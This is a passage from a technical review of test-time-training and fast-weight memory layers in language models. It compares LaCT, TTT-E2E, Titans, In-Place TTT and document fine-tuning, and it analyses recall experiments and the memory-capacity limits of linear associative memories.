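$$z_t = W_0\,\phi_t(q_t) + \sum_{s \le t} g_s\,\bigl(\phi_{s-1}(k_s)^\top \phi_t(q_t)\bigr).$$

The first term comes from the starting weights. The rest is the formula for linear attention, with $g_s$ replacing the value and features replacing the raw keys and queries. Momentum only rescales each $g_s$. The theorem extends Sun and colleagues' result for a single matrix to inner networks of any depth, if the network's last layer is linear with no bias term and the network takes one gradient step per token.

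This view makes the experiments less puzzling. Reversing the update flips the sign of $g_s$, which the outer loop can undo elsewhere in the network. Queries and keys don't have to resemble each other, because the network can learn a different role for each. Using a single vector for both still gives two sets of features, because the inner network changes between the write and the read.

However, a layer that looks up its old answers and corrects them still counts as linear attention under the theorem. In the bolts-and-screws example, the delta rule ended with the weights 3 × (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which is a sum of keys times numbers, as the theorem requires. The −0.8 is the rule's error for screws, and it depends on everything the layer stored earlier, whereas in ordinary linear attention a token's value depends only on that token's vector.

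Some real designs also fit the theorem imperfectly. TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP apply layer normalization after the last matrix, so their inner models don't end in a linear layer. LaCT rescales its weights after every update, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents writing the state as a simple sum over tokens. They also treat LaCT's optimizer, Muon, as if it acted on each token's contribution separately, but it acts on the combined gradient. Suppose three tokens write the same key-value pair and a fourth writes another, with both key and value at right angles to the first. If Muon acted on each token separately, the writes would add up to strengths of 3 and 1, but because it acts on the combined gradient, it gives both pairs the same strength.

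### How much the extra machinery adds

Liu and colleagues then stripped LaCT down to plain linear attention, one component at a time. Each row in this table includes all the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Perplexity | View synthesis (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Full LaCT | 16.43 | 25.94 |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 |
| Stop rescaling the weights | 16.31 | 25.93 |
| Use one matrix instead of an MLP | 16.23 | 25.71 |
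| Remove per-token learning rates | 16.12 | 25.70 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 |
| Remove Muon | 16.80 | 25.73 |

The paper describes the full model as only marginally better than linear attention, with a perplexity 0.87 points lower (15.93 versus 16.80). But 15.93 is the perplexity of the variant that updates only its last layer. The original LaCT is 0.37 points better than linear attention.

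Calling 0.87 marginal is also debatable. It corresponds to about 0.05 in average loss, roughly fifty times the difference that Tandon and colleagues treat as insignificant in their own experiments. Nearly all of it appears in the last row, when Muon is removed. Muon, the component that fits the linear-attention formula least well, therefore helps the stripped-down language model most.

The rest of the table does support Liu and colleagues' complaint that the designs are needlessly complicated. The usual reason for a deep memory, given in *ParaTTT* (2026), is that a nonlinear inner model can adapt the features it reads and writes with, as well as the final readout. But in LaCT, freezing those features improved perplexity by half a point. Once the features are fixed and the rescaling is removed, a GPU can also compute the updates in parallel, which made the layer up to four times faster at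 inference and the whole language model 1.19 times faster to train.

### Storing with a minus sign

The ascent experiment does not rule out the storage account. With LaCT's alignment loss and a matrix memory, descent adds $vk^\top$ to the memory and ascent subtracts it. If bolts cost 3, the ascent memory returns −3 for bolts, and the next matrix in the network can correct the sign by multiplying by −1. The inner loss gets worse because it measures agreement with +3, even though the memory still contains the price.

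In a published reply, *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) turns this into a proof. For a layer with an alignment loss and a linear last layer, gradient ascent from last-layer weights $W_0$ gives exactly the same outputs as gradient descent from $-W_0$, provided the slow matrix $P$ applied to the layer's output is replaced by $-P$. Because Liu and colleagues retrained their models, the outer loop could learn whichever signs suited the rule, so similar perplexity can't show that a working memory is absent. Hu doesn't claim that separately trained models must arrive at matching solutions. Hu also points out that ViTTT's test reversed only some of the updates, because the code flips those of one component but not those of a convolution.

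With a squared-error loss, the sign is harder to absorb, because ascent adds the memory's existing output again where descent would subtract it. Hu trained a small classifier with this kind of loss, using either descent or ascent. In each episode, the classifier was given 12 labeled examples drawn from eight classes and then had to classify a new one. Accuracy was 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So the direction mattered, though the ascent model clearly learned to use its examples.

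Hu also intervened in trained TTT-Linear models without retraining them. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 11.34 on *War and Peace*, read in windows of 2,048 tokens. Flipping the sign raised perplexity to 1,530, which shows that a trained model depends on the sign it was trained with. Switching off the updates raised it to 50.6. Some of that increase may again come from a mismatch with training, but the model clearly relies on what it writes. Removing only the part of each update that comes from the memory's current prediction, while keeping the update the same size, raised perplexity to only 11.66. On this text, then, writing mattered far more than subtracting what the memory already predicted. The test is narrow because it uses one famous novel, which the model may have seen in training, and Hu did not test whether the model can replace an old fact with a new one.

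The results about queries are open to a similar objection. If every query were the matching key multiplied by −1, the two clouds would not overlap at all, yet a matrix memory would return the right value with its sign flipped. (The objection is weaker for an MLP memory like LaCT's, which may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.)

Liu and colleagues argue that replacing queries with keys would disrupt ordinary attention because each token would mostly match itself. But LaCT's language model reads from its memory before it writes the current chunk, so a token's own key-value pair isn't in memory yet. Reading with a key retrieves what earlier tokens with similar keys stored, which is still a lookup by similarity. They also don't say whether they retrained the model for this experiment. If they did, the outer loop could have learned a key that works for both writing and reading.

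View synthesis gives the clearest evidence that these layers retain something. In LaCT's design for this task, window attention covers only one image at a time, so information about the input photographs can reach the new view only through the fast weights. The model rendered scenes about equally well with the sign reversed and with keys in place of queries, so its fast weights must have held information about the scene in every case.

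### Asking for the stored pairs directly

None of the language experiments by Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could return a particular fact, and perplexity is a poor measure of recall. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) looked for tokens that complete a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same text, where recall should help most. Only 1.7% of tokens in their sample of web text qualified, and on those the loss of their linear-attention models was up to 0.22 higher than that of a model with ordinary attention. Averaged over the whole text, the gap is less than 0.004, which would move a perplexity of 16.43 by about 0.06, so a model could lose much of its recall without any visible change in the tables above.

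These layers do return stored pairs when researchers train them to recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single linear-attention layer to memorize pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens, and it returned 3,018 of the 4,096 pairs. They also found that ordinary language-model training did not reliably teach a linear-attention model to copy from its context.

Kuratov and colleagues ran a similar test on small LaCT and TTT-Linear models, removing the original text before asking the question. TTT-Linear returned 96.9% of values correctly with 16 pairs in memory and 38.6% with 64. LaCT averaged 62.5% with 64 pairs, but its three runs varied widely, with the best reaching 91.6%.

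Linear attention is itself an associative memory, of a kind that *Depth Memory* (2026) traces to Kohonen's work of 1972, so a layer can be linear attention and still retain information. Liu and colleagues do undermine the idea that these layers are useful because they fit their key-value pairs as closely as possible, and they thereby undermine the case for ever more elaborate inner loops. Their argument applies only to key-value binding, and they exclude TTT-E2E, in which the inner loop minimizes the network's own prediction loss.

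### An independent test of Titans

Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, but they put off testing this until an implementation became available. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had also lacked an implementation, so in *Titans Revisited* they rebuilt the model from the description in the original paper. That paper didn't specify whether predictions come from every chunk or only the last one, how the output returns to the chunk's original length after the model adds retrieved material, or how many heads and layers the attention has. It also didn't isolate the effect of updating the memory at test time, so readers couldn't tell how much of the reported performance came from those updates.

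The replication is small, with sequences of 128 to 512 tokens split into chunks of 32 to 128, so it can't show how the memory performs on long documents. On news articles with some words masked, the rebuilt Titans guessed 5.51% of the missing words correctly, compared with 5.23% without the memory and 5.58% for a standard Transformer. The memory helped more in film recommendation, where it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.34 to 0.44. This score is higher when the right film appears nearer the top of the list. BERT4Rec, an established recommendation model, did slightly better at 0.45.

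Attention in the rebuilt model covers one chunk at a time, so these gains suggest that the memory carried something useful from chunk to chunk. They don't show how much the updates contributed, because the comparison removes the whole module, including everything it learned in training. In another independent test, *On Memory* (2025) added Titans-style memories to world models, which predict the next frame of a scene. The modified models did worse than the baseline on most measures of image reconstruction.

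Di Nepi and colleagues then trained on 30% of the news dataset, froze the Transformer, and continued updating only the memory's weights, using the key-value loss. Over 50 passes, the scores changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that they slowly declined. Accuracy was only about 0.055, but a change that small is still less than 2% of it. They suspect that the frozen key and value projections no longer suited the memory as it changed.

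This experiment measured whether continued updates make the model better at news in general. A memory could fail at that and still retain the previous chunk of one article. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a developer could freeze most of a model and rely on its memory layers to keep improving it.

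## What changes when the whole network trains on the text it reads?

A key-value-binding layer trains on its own loss, and lowering that loss is useful only if it helps the rest of the network. Tandon and colleagues drop this loss in their method, TTT-E2E. The inner loop instead minimizes the next-token loss at the network's output, which developers also use to train and evaluate the whole model.

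The model reads a chunk of $b$ tokens and predicts each one before seeing it. It then takes one gradient step on the average loss and reads the next chunk with the new weights:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{chunk } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

The fast weights learn whatever would have made the chunk easier to predict, and the memory has no keys, values or queries of its own. In the contract negotiation, a new defined term that appears in every clause would make many of the gradients point in the same direction, while the price of €41.35 contributes only five of the thousand or so gradients in its chunk.

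So far this is dynamic evaluation with larger steps. The main addition is an outer loop that prepares the model for the updates.

### Why the starting weights matter

Ordinary training looks for starting weights $W_0$ that predict well if nothing changes. TTT-E2E treats every training text as if it were a test text, runs the updates on it, and minimizes the loss that results. With one update per token, the two objectives are

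$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{E2E}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a network has to output $a = 1$ for texts with British spelling and $a = -1$ for texts with American spelling, and the two kinds are equally common. Its output is $uw$, where $u$ is a slow weight and $w$ a fast one, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uw - a)^2$. Without updates, the network does best by outputting 0 for every text. It can do this with $w = 0$, and the loss is then 0.5 whatever $u$ is.

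The model now takes one gradient step on the first word of a text, with a learning rate of 0.1. The fast weight becomes $0.1ua$, so the next output is $0.1u^2a$. If $u$ is 1, the output has moved a tenth of the way to the right answer and the loss is 0.405. If $u$ is about 3.16, the output is exactly right and the loss is 0. Ordinary training gives these two networks the same loss, because they differ only in how well they learn. The outer loop measures the loss after the update, so it can find the better one.

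To do so, it has to differentiate through the update, which already contains a gradient. For a text of two chunks,

$$\nabla_{W_0}\,\ell_2(W_1) = \bigl(I - \eta\,\nabla^2 \ell_1(W_0)\bigr)\,\nabla \ell_2(W_1).$$

The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2\ell_1$, describes how the first chunk's gradient changes with the starting weights. Computing these "gradients of gradients" takes more computation than any other part of the method.

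Tandon and colleagues tested the idea on a two-block Transformer without attention, so it saw only the current token when predicting the next. On sequences of 128 tokens, updating the weights after every token barely helped if they had been trained in the ordinary way. When the outer loop trained the weights instead, the network predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

Naive updating can still help in other settings. Krause and colleagues cut perplexity on WikiText-2 by a third without an outer loop, but their model kept learning across neighbouring articles. With only 128 tokens to learn from, a model depends much more on its initial weights.

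### The full design

Updating after every token is slow, and a single unusual token can produce a gradient large enough to ruin the weights. The full model therefore updates once per chunk of about 1,000 tokens. Like LaCT, it uses sliding-window attention for the text within a chunk. Tandon and colleagues set the window to 8,000 tokens.

They update only the MLPs, because changing the attention, normalization or embedding layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. They also update only the last quarter of the network's blocks (8 of 32 in the largest model). Each of these blocks gets a second MLP that stays frozen to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. To keep the total number of weights the same as in the baselines, they make the MLPs throughout the network narrower.

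When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own output, taking a gradient step each time that output fills a chunk. To check whether this self-training does damage, Tandon and colleagues had models continue books for 8,000 tokens and measured how well another model, Qwen-3-8B-Base, could predict the continuations. The text from TTT-E2E was easier to predict than the text from a full-attention model. This rules out a collapse into nonsense but not dull text, which is also easy to predict.

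Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that much of their method has a precedent. In 2022, Clark and colleagues trained the starting values of an MLP that updates on next-token loss, but they placed it at the end of a model with full attention, so the compute per token still grew with the length of the text.

### Which parts of the design help?

Tandon and colleagues also reached TTT-E2E from the other direction, by starting with LaCT's key-value binding and changing one thing at a time. These are the losses of 760-million-parameter models on texts of 8,000 tokens:

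| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sliding window, no updates | 2.827 |
| Key-value binding | 2.818 |
| The same, reading with keys instead of queries | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss, small memories in every block | 2.806 |
| TTT-E2E: next-token loss, large memories in the last quarter | 2.805 |

Replacing the loss accounts for most of the improvement. (Reading with keys made almost no difference, as Liu and colleagues also found with LaCT.)

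The last step replaces the small memories in all 24 blocks with full-sized MLP memories in six of them, which increases the number of fast weights from 18 million to 88 million. The larger memory is also faster to update because the gradient passes back through only a quarter of the network. Processing 1,000 tokens takes 0.0086 seconds instead of 0.017. The change hardly lowers the loss at this length.

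The size of the memory matters a lot for longer texts. Using the same 24-block model, Tandon and colleagues updated the last 1, 3, 6 or 12 blocks and tested each version at increasing lengths. The versions that updated 1 or 3 blocks could not keep pace with full attention as the text grew. Updating 6 blocks was enough to keep pace, and updating 12 worked about as well. They chose to update a quarter of the blocks at every model size, though they note that even longer texts might need more.

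### The main experiment

Tandon and colleagues trained their largest models, which have 3 billion parameters, on 164 billion tokens. They first trained each type of model on web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on books for each context length they tested, up to 128,000 tokens, and measured the loss on held-out books.

TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length, and the gap stayed about the same from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The recurrent models Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which had the same 8,000-token attention window, did worse relative to full attention as the text got longer. At 128,000 tokens, adding TTT-E2E to the sliding-window model without updates took it from the highest loss of all the models to the lowest.

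TTT-E2E also read a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100, because its work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a blog post about the research, says it is 35 times as fast at 2 million tokens and suggests that the field might reach a basic solution to long context in 2026. But the loss measurements stop at 128,000 tokens, so there is no evidence that the model would still predict well at 2 million.

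### How much of the lead is memory?

The main result is the lead over full attention, but this is poor evidence of retention. Full attention has access to the whole text, so a model can't outperform it by retaining more.

The breakdown by position supports this. Most of TTT-E2E's average lead comes from the earlier tokens, and by the end of the text the two models are close. TTT-E2E already leads in the first 1,000 tokens, before it has made any updates. At that point both models carry out the same computation and differ only in their weights.

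Tandon and colleagues have a plausible explanation. An ordinary model's weights have to work for every position in the text, whereas TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to work for the first chunk, because later chunks get their own weights. That would be a real advantage, but it would come from specializing the weights to each chunk.

An experiment with window sizes supports the same conclusion. In the 760-million-parameter models, TTT-E2E lowered the loss by about 0.02 even when the attention window covered the entire text. The gain didn't shrink much as the window grew, whereas one would expect it to if the updates were mainly making up for text outside the window.

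In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the loss curves off the published plot. Over the first 8,000 tokens, before the sliding window has dropped anything, the gap between TTT-E2E and full attention stayed roughly constant. Their own method makes extra passes over recent text to refine the attention cache, and its gap to an unmodified model widens as the text accumulates. They didn't run the two methods side by side, and they have a competing method to promote, but the curves suggest that TTT-E2E gets little extra benefit from its updates while attention still covers all the text.

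Comparing the sliding-window model with and without updates is more informative. Both versions can attend to only the last 8,000 tokens. Without updates, the model's loss falls further behind that of full attention as the text gets longer, but updates prevent this. A fixed advantage on the early tokens can't explain a difference that grows with length, so the fast weights must be supplying information that the window has lost. The block experiment supports this interpretation, since shrinking the memory made the model fall behind again on longer texts.

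But some of the growth may come from training. The losses of the plain sliding-window model, Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and the key-value-binding model rose beyond 32,000 tokens rather than leveling off. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on fewer, longer texts per batch, which makes the gradients noisier. These models couldn't use the extra text well enough to make up for the noise. The sliding-window model's loss at 128,000 tokens therefore reflects noisier fine-tuning as well as a short memory.

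The comparison also doesn't show how far back the useful information comes from. The weights might hold the vocabulary of the first chapter, or they might mostly reflect the last 20,000 tokens, which already extend well beyond the window. One could test this by replacing the first half of a book with half of another book and measuring how much the loss near the end rises. On needle tests, which measure exact recall, TTT-E2E did no better than the plain sliding window.

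Any hybrid of this kind is worth comparing with a version that never updates. *Modular TTT* (2026) made this comparison for LaCT with a window and a chunk size of 512 tokens. At 930 million parameters, the loss was 2.4009 with the fast-weight branch and 2.4012 without it, and at 160 million parameters the model without it was slightly better. In that setup, sliding-window attention accounted for nearly all of the model's performance. The updates clearly help more in Tandon and colleagues' experiments. When the chunk was as long as the training text, so that no update ever took effect, the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model had a loss of 2.825, almost the same as the plain Transformer's.

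### What it costs

Training TTT-E2E takes 3.4 times as long as training a full-attention model at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it is 1.2 times faster, but developers do most of their training on short texts. Training is slow partly because FlashAttention, the widely used fast attention code, doesn't support gradients of gradients. The model also has to recompute many intermediate results because storing every version of the fast weights would take too much memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest two fixes they had not tried, which are writing a custom attention kernel and starting from an ordinary pretrained Transformer, with the outer loop added only late in training.

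TTT-E2E also uses more memory during inference. A server normally handles many users with a single copy of the weights, but TTT-E2E needs a separate copy of the fast weights for each text, and the chip has to move all of these copies through its memory while generating. Lee and colleagues estimate that the 3-billion-parameter model's fast weights take up 1.29 GB per text, on top of 2.5 GB for the attention cache at 8,000 tokens. That is 51.6% more than a full-attention model stores at the same length, so the comparison of losses at 8,000 tokens isn't quite fair.

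On long texts, however, full attention needs more memory than TTT-E2E because its cache grows in proportion to the text. On the same assumptions, the cache would reach about 40 GB at 128,000 tokens, while TTT-E2E would still need less than 4 GB.

Nobody knows yet whether the results hold for much larger models. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Lee and colleagues, nearly a thousand times as many as the largest TTT-E2E model. The lead over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters and as training data grew to about 48 billion tokens. Beyond those points it mostly levelled off. It still declined slightly for larger models, but Tandon and colleagues expect that decline to disappear. A newer tokenizer improved the lead by about 0.01, and with an older dataset the lead kept shrinking as training data grew.

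All the tests also used base models, which continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. So the loss results can't show whether an updated model would still follow the buyer's ban on exclusivity clauses.

There seems to be no published replication of the main loss result at 3 billion parameters or more. ChideraIbe123, in *[Non-record] E2E TTT at 27M scale*, reported a change of only about 0.001 bits per byte, but in an informal code submission whose model was less than a quarter the size of the smallest one Tandon and colleagues trained. *Anchor* (2026) comes closer to the suggestion about pretrained models. It converts Llama-3.1-8B, a released 8-billion-parameter model, into a sliding-window model with a test-time-training module initialized using next-token loss. The converted model performed close to the original, but its design differs from TTT-E2E, so the result doesn't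 directly test the claims about TTT-E2E.

### Updating models that already exist

Most organizations won't retrain a large model from scratch to try out fast weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead turns part of an existing model into fast weights. Each MLP in a modern Transformer ends with a matrix that converts its internal activations back into the network's main vector. In-Place TTT updates that matrix and leaves everything else frozen, including attention.

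For each chunk, the method takes the MLP's internal activations $Z$ as keys and builds values $\hat{V}$ from the tokens that come next. The update is

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\hat{V}^\top Z.$$

This is the additive rule from key-value binding with a new choice of value, so it can't correct what it has already stored. But no chunk's update depends on the current state of the matrix being updated, so a GPU can compute the updates for all chunks in parallel and add them up. The method is not end-to-end in the way TTT-E2E is, because the inner loop never uses the network's actual predictions. The fast weights return to their original values after each document.

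Feng and colleagues justify the new values with a theorem. Suppose "unit price" came before "€41.35" early in the text, and "unit price" now appears again. A memory that stored the next token as the value returns the figure, while one that stored the current token returns something like "price", which is already in the input. Under some simplifying assumptions, such as token vectors that barely overlap, they prove that storing the next token raises the score of the right continuation, while storing the current token barely changes it. The theorem covers only a single block in isolation, though. In a deep network, earlier attention layers can copy the previous token into the current one's vector, and an ordinary key-value layer could then link the two.

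"Drop-in" is how Feng and colleagues describe the method, but it still needs a lot of preparation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens, and gave an identical model without fast weights the same training. They then tested both on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. These are the average scores in percent:

| Tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
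|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without updates | 96.6 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| With updates | 96.1 | 95.6 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 43.9 |

The advantage starts as a small loss at the shortest length, peaks at 4.4 points at 64,000 tokens, and then falls to 2.2 points, although the paper describes it as consistent and widening. The table has no error bars, but similar gains on Llama-3.1-8B (2.1 points at 64,000 tokens) and Qwen3-14B (2.7 points) make it less likely that the improvement is a fluke.

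These models still have full attention, so their scores don't show that the weights retain text that attention can no longer reach. Some models that Feng and colleagues trained from scratch do provide evidence on this. In one with 4 billion parameters and sliding-window attention, updates raised the RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9 to 26.8, compared with 38.1 for full attention without updates. At 16,000 tokens, twice the training length, the score rose only from 5.1 to 7.6. Updating more layers also helped in a smaller model, which agrees with Tandon and colleagues' finding about memory size.

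*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces Feng and colleagues' values, which come from raw token vectors, with values computed from the network's internal state at the next position. That state reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, the method improved Llama-3.1-8B by 5.6 points and Mistral-7B-v0.3 by 3.7 over the base models.

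### Fine-tuning on one document

The most direct approach is to fine-tune an ordinary model on the document, ask the question, and then restore the original weights. *ETT* (Zahirnia, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025) does this without an outer loop. It cuts the document into pieces of 512 tokens that overlap by 32, shuffles them into batches, and trains on all of them ten times. A text of 32,000 tokens makes about 67 pieces. The model then answers with only the instruction in its context, so anything it uses from the document has to come from its weights.

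Zahirnia and colleagues tested two small, old models on the 21 tasks of LongBench. The average score rose from 9.85 to 12.27 for GPT-Large, which normally has a context window of 1,000 tokens, and from 15.04 to 18.34 for Phi-2. Memory use doesn't grow with the length of the document, but full fine-tuning needs extra memory equal to three times the model's size for gradients and optimizer data.

Those gains are modest for a model fine-tuned ten times on the text it has to answer questions about. Half of GPT-Large's improvement comes from two code-completion tasks, where learning local patterns helps a lot. On finding the right passage in English, GPT-Large's score fell from 3.47 to 3.33 and Phi-2's stayed at 14.29, though Phi-2's rose from 4.76 to 19.05 on the Chinese version. The pieces are also short and in random order, so the model never trains on a connection between two distant parts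 of the document.

Updating only some of the weights could work better than updating all of them. For GPT-Large, fine-tuning just the first layer of each MLP scored 12.57, compared with 11.30 for the whole model. For Phi-2, the first layer scored 18.33, the whole model 17.33 and the second layer 16.75. The abstract credits the second layer, but the first did better in the paper's results. Updating only the attention projections worked almost as well as the first layer for Phi-2 (18.31) but was the worst choice for GPT-Large (11.11).

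In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first marks the passages that seem relevant to the question and then trains only on those. On LongBench-v2, they cover 39% of the document on average. In one example from the paper, training made attention to the marked passage stronger and steadier but had little effect on attention to the surrounding text. The document was still in the model's context, so the update worked at least partly by changing what the model attends to. This method also requires the question before training, while a model that updates as it reads doesn't need it in advance.

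## How are memory capacity and expressiveness measured?

A model has to fit everything it retains of a text into a fixed number of weights, whether it updates one matrix per layer or a quarter of its network. What it can do with those weights depends on its memory capacity and its expressiveness. Memory capacity is how much information the hidden state can hold and return, measured in bits or key-value pairs. Expressiveness is the range of functions of the input that the model can compute, regardless of how much it stores.

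The contract negotiation requires both capacity and expressiveness. The model needs capacity to keep forty prices apart. It needs expressiveness if thirty of the emails each ask for two clauses to trade places and the buyer wants to know where the exclusivity clause ended up. The answer is one small number that takes hardly any room to store, but the model has to apply thirty swaps in the right order to get it.

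### Counting bits

The simplest bound on capacity comes from copying. A model reads $n$ tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of $V$, and must then repeat them using only its hidden state. There are $V^n$ possible texts, and a state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ different values. If two texts leave the model in the same state, it will repeat the same tokens after both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Copying every text correctly therefore requires $2^b \ge V^n$, or

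$$b \ge n \log_2 V.$$

A state of $b$ bits can be right for at most $2^b$ of the $V^n$ possible texts, so each bit it falls short of the $n \log_2 V$ needed to distinguish them all halves the best possible success rate. A model that is ten bits short succeeds on at most one text in 1,024. Any state of fixed size eventually becomes too small as the text grows, while full attention avoids this limit because its list of stored keys and values grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues established limits of this kind in 2024, as Raghavan, Grover and colleagues (2026) note in *Double-Take*.

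With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each random token takes 17 bits to store, so a sequence of 128,000 random tokens takes about 2.2 million bits. Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model has 88 million fast weights. If each could hold 2 bits, they would hold 176 million bits in total, about 80 times what the sequence requires. Real text needs fewer bits than random tokens because the model can predict much of it. At a loss of 2.8 nats per token, roughly what these models reach on web text, each token adds only about 4 bits of new information on average.

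The figure of 2 bits is optimistic, though. It comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured how many facts a language model holds after seeing each one many times in ordinary training. A model that updates its weights on a text reads that text once. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, it takes about 128 gradient steps, and a price mentioned once in the text contributes to only one of them. Still, 88 million weights would be enough unless storage dropped to a fortieth of a bit per weight. The largest TTT-E2E model has even more fast weights, yet it lost nearly all the pass-keys in its needle test. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to explain lost facts.

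### Testing recall

The counting bound concerns what a state could hold in principle. Researchers mostly use multi-query associative recall to measure what a trained model can actually store and return. The model reads a list of random key-value pairs, then sees some of the keys again and must give their values. The pairs are new in every test, so the model can't answer from facts it learned in training. Researchers get an estimate of capacity by adding pairs until accuracy drops.

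Raghavan and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues with showing, in 2023 and 2024, that weak recall explains a substantial part of the gap between attention and more efficient models, and that recall worsens as the state gets smaller.

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, tested how well a 14-million-parameter variant of DeltaNet with two 64 × 64 fast-weight matrices could recall key-value pairs. Each test text arranged 32 tokens in a random circle, with each token serving as the key for the next. The model picked the right value from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time. Setting the first matrix to zero just before the question cut accuracy to chance or below, while zeroing the second barely changed it, so the pairs were stored in the first matrix.

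The tokens came from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, so the whole circle takes at most 500 bits to write down. The two matrices occupy 262,144 bits. Near-perfect recall therefore used less than 0.2% of the raw space, so the counting bound does little to constrain a model in practice.

Larson also put filler between the pairs and the question, and accuracy stayed the same as the context grew to 1,798 tokens, so distance alone didn't make the model forget the pairs. But the filler was repeated tokens and added no new pairs, whereas new facts in real emails compete with old ones.

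With 48 pairs the model performed no better than chance, but it had only a quarter of the training time, so the test doesn't locate the limit. The Transformer in the same study stayed near chance on 32 pairs in all eleven configurations, with up to 44.6 million parameters. Capacity can't have been the problem, because its cache contained every pair. In *ParaTTT*'s tests, a two-layer attention model solved the task with 64 pairs. A high recall score therefore proves that a model has at least that much capacity, but a low score may only mean that training failed.

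A memory can also store the wrong associations despite having enough room. Raghavan and colleagues started with a LaCT-style memory with keys and values of 32 numbers each, and its recall dropped quickly as they added key-value pairs. Taking five gradient steps per chunk instead of one didn't solve the problem while they kept LaCT's rescaling, because each rescaling turned the weights further towards the current chunk and erased older chunks. Without the rescaling, a few partial steps gave near-perfect recall with 16 pairs and 93% with 32.

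They then placed each key and its value at different positions, like "unit price" and "€41.35" in a contract. Recall fell to 10%, the chance level, with both the original and improved memories, because the layer still paired each token's key with the same token's value. Mixing each token with the two before it raised recall to 92%. Earlier layers can do this mixing in a full language model, but the experiment shows that extra capacity does not help if the memory never stores the needed association.

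Recall tests on real documents give a similar picture to the synthetic ones. On SWDE, a set of web pages from which the model must extract particular facts, *ParaTTT* compared models with 1.3 billion parameters:

| | Facts extracted from web pages (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 75.3 | 15.04 |
| ParaTTT | 62.8 | 15.21 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 59.0 | 15.78 |
| Mamba2 | 56.7 | 15.42 |

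ParaTTT is a test-time-training layer with a small MLP as its memory. Its perplexity is only about 1% worse than attention's, but it fails on an additional eighth of the web pages. In the smaller, 340-million-parameter ParaTTT model, replacing the delta rule with an additive write in the memory's hidden layer raised perplexity only slightly, from 25.46 to 25.62, but lowered the score on web pages from 41.9% to 28.4%.

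### How many pairs fit in a matrix?

The capacity of the simplest memory, a single matrix, has been known exactly since 2026. Suppose a $d \times d$ matrix $W$ must store $p$ pairs of random vectors $(k_i, v_i)$. Given a key $k_i$, the memory assigns each stored value $v_j$ the score $v_j^\top W k_i$. Recall succeeds if the correct value $v_i$ scores highest for every key.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for large memories the limit is

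$$\frac{p \ln p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Some matrix can retrieve all the pairs below this load, but none can above it. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same threshold with methods from statistical physics, after simplifying the problem by giving each key a separate set of candidate values.

The $d^2$ is expected because the matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers. The logarithm arises because the right value must score higher than every wrong one. Suppose all scores are scaled so that a wrong value's score varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of $p$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$. The right value's score is about $d/\sqrt{p}$, since more pairs create more noise. It is the highest if $d/\sqrt{p} > \sqrt{2 \ln p}$, which is equivalent to $d^2 > 2p \ln p$.

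An additive memory holds fewer pairs because its right scores also vary randomly, and the lowest of the $p$ right scores falls about $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$ below their average. The average must therefore be twice as high, which requires $d^2 > 8p \ln p$, or a load of at most 1/8. The best matrix avoids this by raising all the right scores to nearly the same level, just above the wrong scores.

Solving the two formulas for $p$ gives these numbers of pairs:

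| $d$ | Entries in the matrix | Best possible matrix | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 350 | 109 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 1,160 | 350 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 48,600 | 13,800 |

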